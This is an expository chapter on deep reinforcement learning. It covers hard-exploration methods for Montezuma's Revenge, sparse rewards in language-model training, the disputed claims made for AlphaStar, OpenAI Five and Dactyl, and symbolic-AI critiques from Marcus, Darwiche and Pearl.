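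### Learning from someone else's game

People can avoid most of this exploration by watching a good player. In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) trained an agent with the help of gameplay videos. The videos had different colours and sizes from the emulator's screen and did not record which buttons the players pressed. So the researchers first trained a network to predict how far apart in time two frames were, or a frame and a snippet of sound. This made the network represent the same moment similarly in different videos. They then placed a checkpoint at every sixteenth frame of one video and gave the agent a reward of 0.5 for each checkpoint it reached in roughly the right order.

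The agent averaged 58,175 points on Montezuma's Revenge, and 37,233 when it received only the checkpoint rewards. The baseline, a plain RL agent, earned no points. The method turned a sparse reward into a dense one without anyone writing the dense reward by hand, but it relied on a person having already explored the game.

Salimans and Chen instead started their agent just before the end of a demonstrator's recorded game and had it practise the remaining moves. Once at least 20% of its attempts matched the demonstrator's score, they moved the starting point slightly earlier, and they repeated this until the agent was playing from the beginning. This method cuts the time needed on a cliff with $N$ positions from on the order of $2^N$ steps to $N^2$, or from about a billion to 900 for 30 positions.

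The agent scored 74,500, more than the demonstration's 71,500, because it picked up extra diamonds on the way. Training took about 50 billion frames, or at least 26 years of play. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration*, a post on the same work, concluded that finding a successful sequence of actions was harder in this game than learning to repeat and adapt it.

Burda and colleagues objected that methods based on demonstrations benefit from the game's determinism, because the same moves always have the same result. The demonstration agent's average score fell to 10,000 when Salimans and Chen tested it with sticky actions. Their method also needed an emulator that could jump to any point in a game. They couldn't get the full method to work on Pitfall! or Gravitar, another hard game.

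### Go-Explore and the emulator

In November 2018, Uber's AI laboratory announced scores far above these. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) argued in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* that agents with novelty bonuses forget promising places. Suppose an agent explores half of one maze, then wanders into another and explores all of it. By then, it may have forgotten how to get back to the unexplored half of the first maze, and the route there is too familiar to earn a bonus.

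Go-Explore keeps a list of places it has reached. It shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 grey pixels and treats screens that look the same at that size as one "cell". It picks a cell from the list, returns to it, takes random actions from there, and records any new cells or better routes. This first phase uses no neural network. In the second phase, a network learns to play from the best routes, using Salimans and Chen's method of starting near the end of a route.

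The resulting networks averaged 35,410 points, slightly more than expert human players. When the researchers defined cells by the explorer's position, room, level and number of keys, the average rose to 469,209. Some networks passed two million, above the human record of 1,219,200.

Go-Explore drew immediate objections because it relied on the game being deterministic (The Register, 2018). It returned to a cell by loading a saved state of the emulator, which is impossible for a robot in the physical world. It could instead have replayed the recorded moves, but this would have been 45 times slower on the first level and would have worked only if the moves always had the same result. The first phase therefore resembled the Brute, the program that had scored well on Atari by memorising joystick moves.

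The researchers replied in December with new tests:

| Method | No sticky actions | Sticky actions in the test only | Sticky actions in the network's training and the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single demonstration | 74,500 | 10,000 | – |
| Go-Explore, shrunken screens | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| Go-Explore, position and keys supplied | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |

The last column shows that the finished networks had not merely memorised a list of moves. This doesn't resolve the objection to the first phase, which still ran without randomness. Lehman and colleagues argued that this was often acceptable because engineers usually train robots in simulators, which they can reset, and called for separate benchmarks for the two situations. For learning directly in the real world, they proposed training a policy to travel back to a chosen cell. *First return, then explore* (2020), published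 in *Nature* in 2021, included a version that did this.

The dispute over domain knowledge was harder to settle. Shrunken screens work well in Montezuma's Revenge because the biggest change on the screen is usually the explorer's position. In Pitfall!, where different rooms can look identical, Go-Explore found no rewards with shrunken screens. The researchers then used their knowledge of the game to choose what else to supply, which was the player's position and the room number. With that information, Go-Explore visited all 255 rooms, and its networks scored more than 20,000.

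### Was the game solved, or the benchmark?

DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) is the best evidence that one method could handle both the hard games and the easy ones. It trained a set of policies that gave different weights to novelty and to distant rewards, and a controller learned which to use in each game. Without demonstrations or saved states, it became the first agent to beat the average human score on all 57 standard Atari games. On Montezuma's Revenge, it scored about 9,400, twice the human average but far below the 34,900 that experts scored.

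In 2018, Irpan doubted that an exploration trick would soon work in every environment. Two years later, Agent57 came close to that within Atari, although it needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of play, to pass the human score on every game.

Most of the earlier methods worked on a narrower range of games. Adrien Ali Taïga and co-workers tested several novelty bonuses in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019). Earlier papers had often changed the bonus, the learning algorithm and the amount of training together, so the researchers used the Rainbow algorithm throughout and changed only the bonus. On the seven Atari games known for hard exploration, the newer bonuses gave no significant improvement. On easier games, they sometimes did worse than plain random exploration. In a conference version the next year, the bonuses raised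 scores on Montezuma's Revenge but brought no meaningful gain on other games.

Bellemare and colleagues had reported a more favourable result in 2016. With their bonus, A3C failed to learn 10 of 60 games, compared with 15 without it. The two findings are compatible, since A3C explored poorly and Rainbow was a stronger starting point. In games where the agent already finds plenty of points, rewarding it for finding new screens also distracts it from scoring.

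Go-Explore and the demonstration methods solved Montezuma's Revenge by using features of the game that most tasks lack, such as saved states or a recorded solution. Researchers had tuned their methods to one game for years, much as an agent overfits to its training levels. Agent57 is the exception, and its results weaken the claim that agents cannot learn from sparse rewards without human help, but they also show how much training such learning takes.

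Researchers still use the game as a test. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) introduces a bonus that an agent earns when its predictions improve. The bonus fades for static because predictions of static never improve. With this bonus, an agent made progress on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. A reimplementation of Never Give Up, the direct predecessor of Agent57, earned nothing in 50 million steps, but the original had trained for far longer.

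### Language models in the temple

A language model has learned from its training data that keys open doors and skulls are dangerous, so it should not need half a million steps to guess where to go. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the seven hard-exploration games. They gave the model no practice, only four frames and a list of actions, and asked which action it would take to beat the game.

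| Game | GPT-4o | Rainbow after 250,000 steps | Rainbow after 25 million steps | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21 | 8 | 32 | 29.6 |
| Gravitar | 500 | 64 | 2,405 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 544 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 8 | 1,513 | 1,188 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o identified the key as its goal but could not time its jumps. In Freeway, where going up is nearly always right, it did much better than Rainbow had after 250,000 steps. So for this model, the difficulty had moved from finding the goal to controlling the character. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to current models. In the turn-based games of ARC-AGI-3, which require no timing, the leading models of 2026 can work out an unstated goal and reach it.

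Other researchers let a language model direct exploration and leave movement to another system. Sasso and colleagues cite Intelligent Go-Explore, in which GPT-4 chooses which promising states to return to, replacing the hand-written rules of the original Go-Explore. In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learns separate skills for Montezuma's Revenge and a planner puts them in order. The experiment covers only the first room, and the researchers supplied the five facts the planner tracks: whether the explorer is at each of four places, and whether it has the key.

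### How pretraining avoids the problem

RL on language models also uses sparse rewards. In RL with verifiable rewards, a model may write thousands of tokens before a program marks its final answer right or wrong. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a network with random weights would produce one particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{47}$ attempts, so RL from scratch would be hopeless.

In 2018, Irpan listed ways deep RL might come to work. In one of them, another method would supply a reasonable starting policy, as imitation of human games did for AlphaGo, and RL would only have to improve it. Pretraining has since supplied such a policy for a very wide range of tasks. A pretrained model may already get the answer right in one attempt out of three.

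The old problem returns when the model almost never succeeds. GRPO, the standard method introduced earlier, samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, or all are right, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that question. With eight answers and a success rate of *p*, the chance of a useful group is

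$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8$$

This is 94% when *p* is 0.3, but only 0.8% when *p* is 0.001. DAPO, a training method that ByteDance researchers and others published in 2025, therefore discards groups in which every answer gets the same mark and samples more questions to replace them. This saves computation, but it cannot teach the model to solve a problem it always gets wrong. DAPO also loosens a limit on how quickly unlikely tokens can become more likely, because without this change, the model's answers soon became nearly identical and it stopped exploring.

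Two experiments described earlier show what can happen when a model starts with too little ability. PPO and GRPO barely improved the smallest Qwen model on the Countdown puzzles, but evolution strategies did improve it, so a low starting success rate did not make progress impossible. In the simulated science laboratory, Liu and colleagues had to use expert demonstrations, the kind of help that had also got agents through Montezuma's Revenge.

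For most tasks, developers avoid the exploration problem by starting from a model that sometimes succeeds and choosing questions of suitable difficulty. The dispute over pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct, is partly about whether RL can also lead a model to solutions it would almost never have sampled before training.

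## Disputed claims for AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and Dactyl

In 2018 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI applied deep RL to problems well beyond Atari games. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional players at StarCraft II, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, and Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand, manipulated a Rubik's cube. Critics agreed that these were real achievements but thought the developers had overstated them.

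Most of the argument was about comparisons with people. A program can win because it makes better decisions, but also because it acts faster, receives more information, plays under rules that suit it, or has practised for far longer.

### AlphaStar's ten wins and one loss

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. Each controls one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg) and sees only the parts of the map near their own units. In December 2018, AlphaStar played five games against each of two professionals, Dario Wünsch ("TLO") and Grzegorz Komincz ("MaNa"), and won all ten. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map. MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players, but TLO normally played Zerg.

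The following month, DeepMind denied in its announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), that speed explained the wins. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to react. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won by making better decisions.

The average number of actions per minute did not show short bursts of speed, which can decide a battle. Five seconds at 500 actions per minute is only about 42 actions, which hardly affects the total for a ten-minute game. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's use of rapid-fire keys had inflated his figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

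Aleksi Pietikäinen published the best-known critique, which Boing Boing summarised. Pietikäinen argued that AlphaStar had played with superhuman speed and precision, and that DeepMind had failed to limit it to what a person can physically do and probably knew this. AlphaStar had first learned by imitating human games, and people often "spam click", repeating a command needlessly. Pietikäinen suspected that AlphaStar could not unlearn the habit. A strict limit would then presumably have crippled it, because it would have wasted many of the actions it was allowed on useless clicks.

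In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) tested the first claim by measuring actions in five-second windows. In AlphaStar's second game against the human player MaNa, MaNa peaked at 615 actions per minute and AlphaStar at 495. But MaNa reached that peak early in the game by switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in combat, with precise commands to individual units.

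Korzekwa then looked at 15 recorded games between professionals. In combat, the players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute, and one won a game with a combat peak of only 215. AlphaStar's combat peak was close to 500 or higher in every win over MaNa. Korzekwa had to judge by eye which actions belonged to a battle, but the gap is large enough to support Pietikäinen's first claim. Korzekwa thought AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but warned that this was harder to prove than many critics assumed.

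AlphaStar also had the advantage of not having to move the game's camera. A human player sees one part of the map at a time and has to move the camera to see another. AlphaStar received a list of every unit on the map except enemy units that its own units couldn't see. DeepMind responded that AlphaStar had switched its attention between areas about 30 times a minute, much like the professionals. DeepMind also trained a version that had to move a camera, which reached nearly the same rating in internal tests.

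MaNa beat a prototype of this camera version in a live match on the day of the announcement. According to a commenter on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, MaNa harassed the agent with a flying transport, and the agent kept sending units that could not shoot at flying targets, when building one suitable fighter would have solved the problem.

The loss does not show how much the camera mattered, because the prototype had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten MaNa. Korzekwa calculated that in DeepMind's training games, agents with about seven days of training had lost to those stronger agents 94% of the time. MaNa might also have found a weakness that the earlier agents shared.

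### Grandmaster under stricter limits

DeepMind changed the conditions before its next test, which took place on Battle.net, the game's public server. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reported the results in *Nature* that October.

| | December 2018 | *Nature* paper, October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three |
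| Maps | One | Four |
| View | All visible units at once | Movable camera |
| Limit on speed | Loose enough for combat bursts near 500 a minute | 22 actions in any five seconds |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Ranked players who had agreed to take part |
| Result | 10 wins in 10 games | 61 wins in 90 games |

The new limit works out at 264 actions a minute, but it is looser than it sounds. According to DeepMind's October post, *AlphaStar* (2019), one of these actions can count as up to three on the game's own counter. Vinyals and colleagues reported that AlphaStar's peaks were well below those of human players, but the human peaks are a poor guide because holding down a key can register as thousands of actions a minute. Korzekwa provides better evidence from games that players believed they had played against AlphaStar on Battle.net. In those games, its peaks were no higher than 380 actions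 a minute on the game's counter and did not occur in combat.

The later results also count against Pietikäinen's explanation. The new AlphaStar had learned from human games too, yet it played well under the stricter limit. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues halved the limit, and the agent's rating fell only from 1,540 to 1,536. With no limit, the rating was 1,392. They suggested that agents that could act faster focused more on perfecting their control of units than on learning varied strategies. Those ratings come from games between programs, so they do not show how much bursts of superhuman speed would help against people.

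On Battle.net, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active European players. This was a more modest result than the ten straight wins had suggested. The game's rating system gives a player rated *r* an approximate chance of beating an opponent rated $r_i$ of

$$P(\text{win})\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{r-r_i}{568}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Vinyals and colleagues estimated TLO's rating at 6,334 from 200 recent games. AlphaStar's ratings were 6,275 with Protoss and 5,835 with Zerg, so the formula gives it a 46% chance against TLO with Protoss and 19% with Zerg. Its new limits were only one reason for the drop, as it also had to handle more races and maps.

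TLO wrote in the paper that AlphaStar's play felt "very fair", but TLO had helped set the limits and co-written the paper. AlphaStar still received a list of units instead of an image, and could select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can. Even so, DeepMind had largely met the objections about speed, the camera and the narrow choice of race and map.

AlphaStar's tests did not settle whether people could learn to beat it. An agent can overfit to the opponents it trains against, so DeepMind trained its main agents in a league that included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. In the smaller experiments, adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. But AlphaStar played on Battle.net under anonymous accounts, so its opponents there had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that they had not directly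 measured how easily someone could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. Korzekwa saw it trap itself in its base with its own buildings and keep using failing tactics, and MaNa said that a professional could still spot weaknesses.

### A start from human replays

AlphaStar's use of human games matters more to the from-scratch claim than its clicking speed. StarCraft has the same exploration problem as Montezuma's Revenge, on a larger scale. The agent has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won. An agent that has learned to fight with ground troops will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, and it is very unlikely to find by chance the long sequence of actions that would make aircraft effective.

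DeepMind avoided much of this problem by training each network to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games. This training alone produced an agent better than 84% of human players. During RL, DeepMind also penalised the agents for straying too far from the imitated policy and rewarded some of them for following building plans taken from human games.

The smaller experiments show how much this helped:

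| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human plans | 1,540 |

On this scale, the weakest built-in opponent that was tested scores 418, so the agent trained by RL alone was far worse than a simple scripted program. It might have improved with more training, since these runs were much shorter than the full run, but DeepMind thought there was "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge. AlphaStar is good evidence for the last-stage claim but not for the from-scratch claim.

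### OpenAI Five and the shrinking list of exceptions

OpenAI Five started from random weights and learned without data from human games. In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one "hero". A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five made roughly 20,000 decisions per hero in that time.

Many researchers had expected such long games to require new kinds of algorithm. OpenAI (2018) reported in June that it had shared this view and been wrong. It used PPO at a very large scale and raised the discount factor during training to 0.9997, so a reward a minute away kept about 87% of its value, compared with almost none in DQN.

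OpenAI Five had help from people through its reward and some hand-written rules. It earned points for things like gold and kills as well as for winning. To stop the two sides from collecting points together, OpenAI subtracted the other team's average reward from each agent's own. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy. In an earlier experiment on a one-against-one version of the game, an agent rewarded only for winning still reached the level of semi-professionals, but it learned about ten times more slowly and didn't become as strong.

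The first version played a much simpler game than professionals do, and OpenAI removed the restrictions in stages:

| Date | Opponents | Heroes available | Reaction time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Amateur and semi-professional teams | The same fixed five for both sides | 80 ms | Won most games |
| 5 August 2018 | Players in the top 0.05% | 18 | 200 ms | Won two, lost one |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Two teams of top professionals | 18 | 200 ms | Lost both |
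| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 17 | 217 ms | Won both |

OpenAI Five's one loss on 5 August came in a game where the audience deliberately chose a bad team of heroes for it. OpenAI (2018) reported that OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game started. In the first game, it chose its own heroes by searching all 11 million possible match-ups and estimated its chance at 95%, although human observers thought the teams were about even. Part of its advantage that day therefore came from being better at choosing heroes from a small pool.

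The courier rules also had a large effect on the games. Dota teams use a courier to carry items to their heroes, and opponents can kill it. Until mid-August, each hero in OpenAI Five's matches had its own invulnerable courier, which brought a constant supply of healing items and let the agents keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. Many viewers complained that this wasn't real Dota. OpenAI switched to a single, vulnerable courier six days before it reported the August losses at The International tournament to paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars. In *The International 2018* (2018), OpenAI said it did not blame the change for the losses and that the agent needed more training and bug fixes. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* describes how both teams spent part of their games trapping the agents in situations they had not learned to escape.

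The Register listed other common objections at the time, including very fast reactions and the ability to see the whole map at once. OpenAI largely met the first by slowing OpenAI Five's reactions. By the OG match, the system reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, close to the roughly 250 milliseconds that *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gave as typical for people.

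The objection that OpenAI Five had easier access to information than human players has not been resolved. At every step, the agent received about 16,000 numbers describing everything its team could see, while a human player has to move the view and click on things to check them. Berner and colleagues replied that they wanted to study strategy instead of vision, and that drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation needed for training many times. They did not think the difference gave the agent a significant advantage, but they never tested a version that lacked this access.

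The small pool of heroes in the win over OG was an even bigger departure from the normal game, which had 117. There are about 4.9 million ways to pick two teams of five from 17 heroes, and about 22 quadrillion from 117. After the August losses, OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. The agent reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new heroes but wasn't improving fast enough to be ready for professionals by April, so OpenAI (2019) went back to a smaller pool. It believed the problem was solvable, but then retired OpenAI Five from competition.

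After that match, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days to see whether people could find reliable ways to beat it. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure includes 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, often because they were losing, but OpenAI Five still won 99.0% of the rest. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times. The result suggests that it was hard but not impossible to exploit, at least for people with only four days to try.

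Unlike the laser-tag agents described earlier, OpenAI Five could also play on a team with people, even though it had trained only with copies of itself. OpenAI had expected this to require separate training.

### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

A physical robot cannot practise for thousands of years, as a simulated player can. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) tried to get around this limit by training Dactyl's networks only in simulation and then running them on a real five-fingered hand. They called the task "a manipulation problem of unprecedented complexity on a real robot".

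A simulator never matches reality exactly, so Akkaya and colleagues trained Dactyl in simulated conditions that their program made more varied and difficult as training progressed. More variety in training had also helped the agents in CoinRun. The network that controlled the hand had a memory, and Akkaya and colleagues saw signs that it used this memory to adapt to the real hand during an attempt. Jacky Liang and Andrey Kurenkov noted that the hand could still manipulate the cube when somebody tied two of its fingers together or pushed the cube, neither of which had happened in training (Liang and Kurenkov, in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*).

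The network learned how to move the fingers to turn the cube's faces. A conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, chose which faces to turn, although the title gave the impression that the network had learned to solve the puzzle. The hand was also unreliable. According to *Cube Controversy*, it succeeded in 60% of attempts when the solution needed 15 rotations or fewer, but in only 20% when it needed 26 or more.

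A small chance of failure at each rotation explains part of the difference. If every rotation independently had a 96.7% chance of success, the hand would complete 15 in a row 60% of the time and 26 in a row 41% of the time. The actual rate for 26 was about half that, so either the hand did worse as attempts went on or it was unlucky in the longer ones.

The cube also had built-in motion sensors and a Bluetooth transmitter, which reported the positions of its parts. A person has to get this information by looking at the cube or feeling it.

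In a tweet that Normcore Tech reproduced, Gary Marcus called OpenAI's blog post about its Rubik's cube work misleading and attached a detailed list of objections. He thought the work was impressive but that "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning" would have been a better title. His broader case against deep learning does not depend on this example.

Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's head of robotics, answered each objection. He said that OpenAI also had results without the sensors, but weaker ones, because the system was worse at working out the cube's state from camera images (Design News' *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*). Exxact, a company that sells computer hardware, defended OpenAI on the solver, pointing out that OpenAI had mentioned Kociemba's algorithm prominently and that three of Marcus's seven points were versions of the same complaint.

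The defence is right that OpenAI hid nothing about the solver, and a network that learned to choose the moves would have added little to robotics, since ordinary programs already do this very quickly. But Marcus was right that the word "solving" would lead many readers to credit the network with the reasoning as well. The objections about the low success rate and the sensors are more serious, because they concern the dexterity OpenAI said it was demonstrating, and they still stand. OpenAI had given up robotics research by July 2021 (Oitzman, 2021, *OpenAI abandons robotics research*).

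### What a comparison should hold equal

Vinyals and colleagues wrote that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" for real-time matches between people and computers. The conditions that must be equal depend on what someone wants to learn from the match. If the question is only whether a program can win at StarCraft, there is no reason to slow it down, because speed is one of a computer's strengths. Korzekwa wanted to know whether AI could make better decisions than people. That comparison requires both sides to have similar speed and information, since a player with much faster control can win a battle with a worse plan.

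Restrictions on the rules and the amount of practice matter more for the claim that deep RL leads to general AI. Leaving out part of a game may remove what the method handles worst, and OpenAI's trouble with 25 heroes suggests that this happened in Dota. The amount of practice a method needs determines whether it could also work on tasks where experience is slow or expensive to collect.

All three systems practised far more than a human professional does. A professional who plays eight hours a day for ten years accumulates about 3.3 years of continuous play. OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years against itself by the time it beat OG, more than 13,000 times as much. In the first version of AlphaStar, an individual agent played for up to 200 years, about 60 times as much as the professional. Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaStar first learned from human games, but StarCraft II and Dota 2 are too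 different for a precise comparison. Marchese reports in *Extremely dextrous robot arm uses AI to solve Rubik's Cube one-handed* that Dactyl had the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated practice.

After the OG match, Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard congratulated OpenAI in a tweet quoted by Packt Hub, but hesitated to conclude much about general AI. He wrote that playing a bounded game with 45,000 years of practice is very different from acting in the world. OpenAI had also conceded in its own announcement that so much experience could be impractical outside a simulator, but pointed to its robot hand, which had already learned to turn a block in simulation and then done it in reality.

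Dactyl's work with the cube strengthened that reply by showing that simulated practice could also carry over to a harder physical task. But this approach works only where somebody can build a good enough simulator.

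## Objections from symbolic AI

Dactyl combined a trained network with a conventional program, and supporters of symbolic AI thought general intelligence would need a similar combination. Symbolic AI stores knowledge as symbols and applies explicit rules to them. One such rule is that if *x* is a parent of *y* and *y* is a parent of *z*, then *x* is a grandparent of *z*. Because *x*, *y* and *z* are variables, the rule holds for any three people, including people new to the program. The program can also combine this rule with others to answer questions its programmer had not anticipated.

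Critics of deep RL from symbolic AI argued that general intelligence needs variables, rules and structured knowledge that can be recombined, and that networks trained on reward do not acquire them. Most wanted to add to neural networks, not replace them. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, compared model-free learners to fast, inflexible intuition and model-based programs to slow, flexible analysis, and argued that robust and general AI would have to integrate the two.

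### Marcus and the odd numbers

The best-known objection came from Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University. His *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) listed ten limits of deep learning, including its need for data, its opacity and its inability to tell causes from correlations. He traced many of them to one problem: a neural network learns a mapping from inputs to outputs that works well only for inputs close to its training examples. A general intelligence has to deal with situations unlike any it has met.

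Gary Marcus argued that people can learn an abstract relation from a definition. If someone tells you that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, you know at once whether you have one. Deep learning, he argued, had no way to do this. He concluded that AI would have to combine deep learning with systems that manipulate symbols.

His simplest evidence was an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones. They copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network would answer 14 (1110).

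The arithmetic of training explains the failure. At each step, a weight that carries an input $x$ changes by

$$\Delta w=-\alpha\,\delta\,x$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and $\delta$ is the error signal. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so $x$ was always zero for the last digit, and the weights from that input never changed. Meanwhile the network learned that the last digit of the answer is always 0.

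But the training examples fitted the rules "copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, then write 0" equally well. The experiment therefore shows that a learner needs suitable assumptions, which need not be symbolic. A convolutional network, for example, uses the same weights at every position, so if it learned to copy a digit at one position, it could copy digits at all of them. Marcus accepted that convolution solves problems of this type, but he saw no general solution within deep learning.

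Marcus applied the same argument to DQN. He disputed a popular video's claim that the agent "realizes" that tunnelling through the wall is the best way to play Breakout. He argued that the agent had no concept of a tunnel or a wall and had only learned what to do in particular situations. He cited A3C's failure at Breakout when researchers moved the paddle, although A3C may never have learned the game properly. He also cited a more convincing result about language. In 2017, Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to passages that 16 question-answering models had to read, and average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

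### What AlphaZero had built in

DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero had mastered Go "starting *tabula rasa*", or from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputed this. He described the abilities of any person or machine as

$$\text{cognition}=f(a,r,k,e)$$

where $a$ stands for innate algorithms, $r$ for innate ways of representing things, $k$ for innate knowledge and $e$ for experience. A true blank slate would have no $r$ or $k$ and almost no $a$.

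AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had a good deal built in. Their programmers supplied the rules, the layout of the board, convolutional layers and a tree search that tries out moves and replies. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that a Go position stays equivalent when the board is rotated or reflected. The programmers left this out for chess, where it isn't true.

DQN had no rules and no search, so in this respect it was closer to a blank slate. Marcus thought it would have failed at Go, and inferred that AlphaZero owed part of its strength to its additional structure. He also suspected that DeepMind had tried DQN on Go and not reported the failure, but gave no evidence. He argued that other tasks would need other innate structure, and proposed ten candidates for general AI, including representations of objects, operations over variables, causality and a capacity to weigh costs and benefits.

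Marcus rated his criticism of the blank-slate claim as stronger than his general case for innate structure, and this seems right. AlphaZero's search and rules provided much of what its network learned from, but DeepMind's programs had become stronger as it removed human games and then the Go-specific symmetries.

He expected that a system able to play both Atari and board games would probably need more innate machinery than either DQN or AlphaZero had. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero played Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games with a single algorithm. It kept AlphaZero's tree search, but learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of getting them from built-in rules. His prediction was therefore wrong, although DeepMind still had to build in the search.

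### A hybrid agent

Marcus considered AlphaZero close to the kind of hybrid he recommended. Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan had already built a small hybrid at Imperial College London, described in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They thought deep RL agents were slow to learn, brittle, opaque and unable to plan, and that symbols could help with all four problems.

In their game, the player moves around a screen and gains a point for touching a cross or loses one for touching a circle. A small neural network, trained beforehand on 5,000 random images, finds the objects and sorts them by shape. A tracking program follows them from frame to frame, on the assumption that objects persist and do not jump far. The agent then learns by Q-learning, with a separate table of values for each pair of object types, and picks the action with the highest total:

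$$a=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_{i,j}Q^{ij}(s^{ij},a')$$

Here $s^{ij}$ is the position of an object of type *j* relative to one of type *i*. A cross one step above the player gives the same $s^{ij}$ anywhere on the screen, so what the agent learns in one layout applies to all the others.

The researchers measured what share of the objects that each agent collected were crosses. Chance is about 50%.

| Training and test layouts | Hybrid agent | DQN |
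|---|---|---|
| Same fixed grid for both | 70% | 100% |
| Random for both | 70% | 50% |
| Fixed grid in training, random in the test | 70% | 50% |

DQN did better on the fixed grid because it found a diagonal path that touched only crosses, but that path was useless in any other layout.

The test favored the hybrid system. DQN had only 100,000 steps to learn, compared with 50 million frames for each Atari game. The screen contained three simple shapes on a plain background, and Garnelo and colleagues had written the tracking rules themselves. They called the system a proof of concept and acknowledged that neural networks might one day carry out the symbolic part.

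### Functions and models

In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, Darwiche (2017) distinguished functions from models. Suppose that pumping air into a balloon raises a lever resting on top of it. A function fitted to measurements can predict the lever's height from the amount of air, but predicting what happens if somebody pinches the balloon requires a model of how the device works.

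Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought deep learning's successes revealed more about the tasks than about neural networks. Some tasks that seemed to require reasoning could be done well enough by fitting a function. The standard for "well enough" had also dropped, since someone reading a translated web page is content with the gist. He did not claim to know how far the approach could go with more data and computing power. He asked whether it could do as well as a competent pupil on a middle-school science test, a standard that language models have since far exceeded.

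### Pearl's ladder of causation

Judea Pearl, also at UCLA, made a mathematical version of this objection. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) distinguished three levels of question. Association concerns what one observation suggests about another, intervention concerns what will happen if someone acts, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened if they had acted differently. Data from one level cannot by themselves answer questions from a higher one.

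An invented example shows the difference between association and intervention. Half the patients in a hospital have a mild form of a disease and half a severe form, and doctors give a drug mainly to the severe cases:

| | Mild | Severe | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share given the drug | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Recovery with the drug | 90% | 50% | 58% |
| Recovery without it | 80% | 40% | 72% |

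Patients who took the drug recovered less often, although it helped in both groups. To find its effect, Pearl's method averages over the severity *z* of the disease:

$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

where $do(x)$ means that someone sets the treatment instead of merely observing it. If everyone took the drug, 70% would recover (the average of 90% and 50%), compared with 60% if nobody did.

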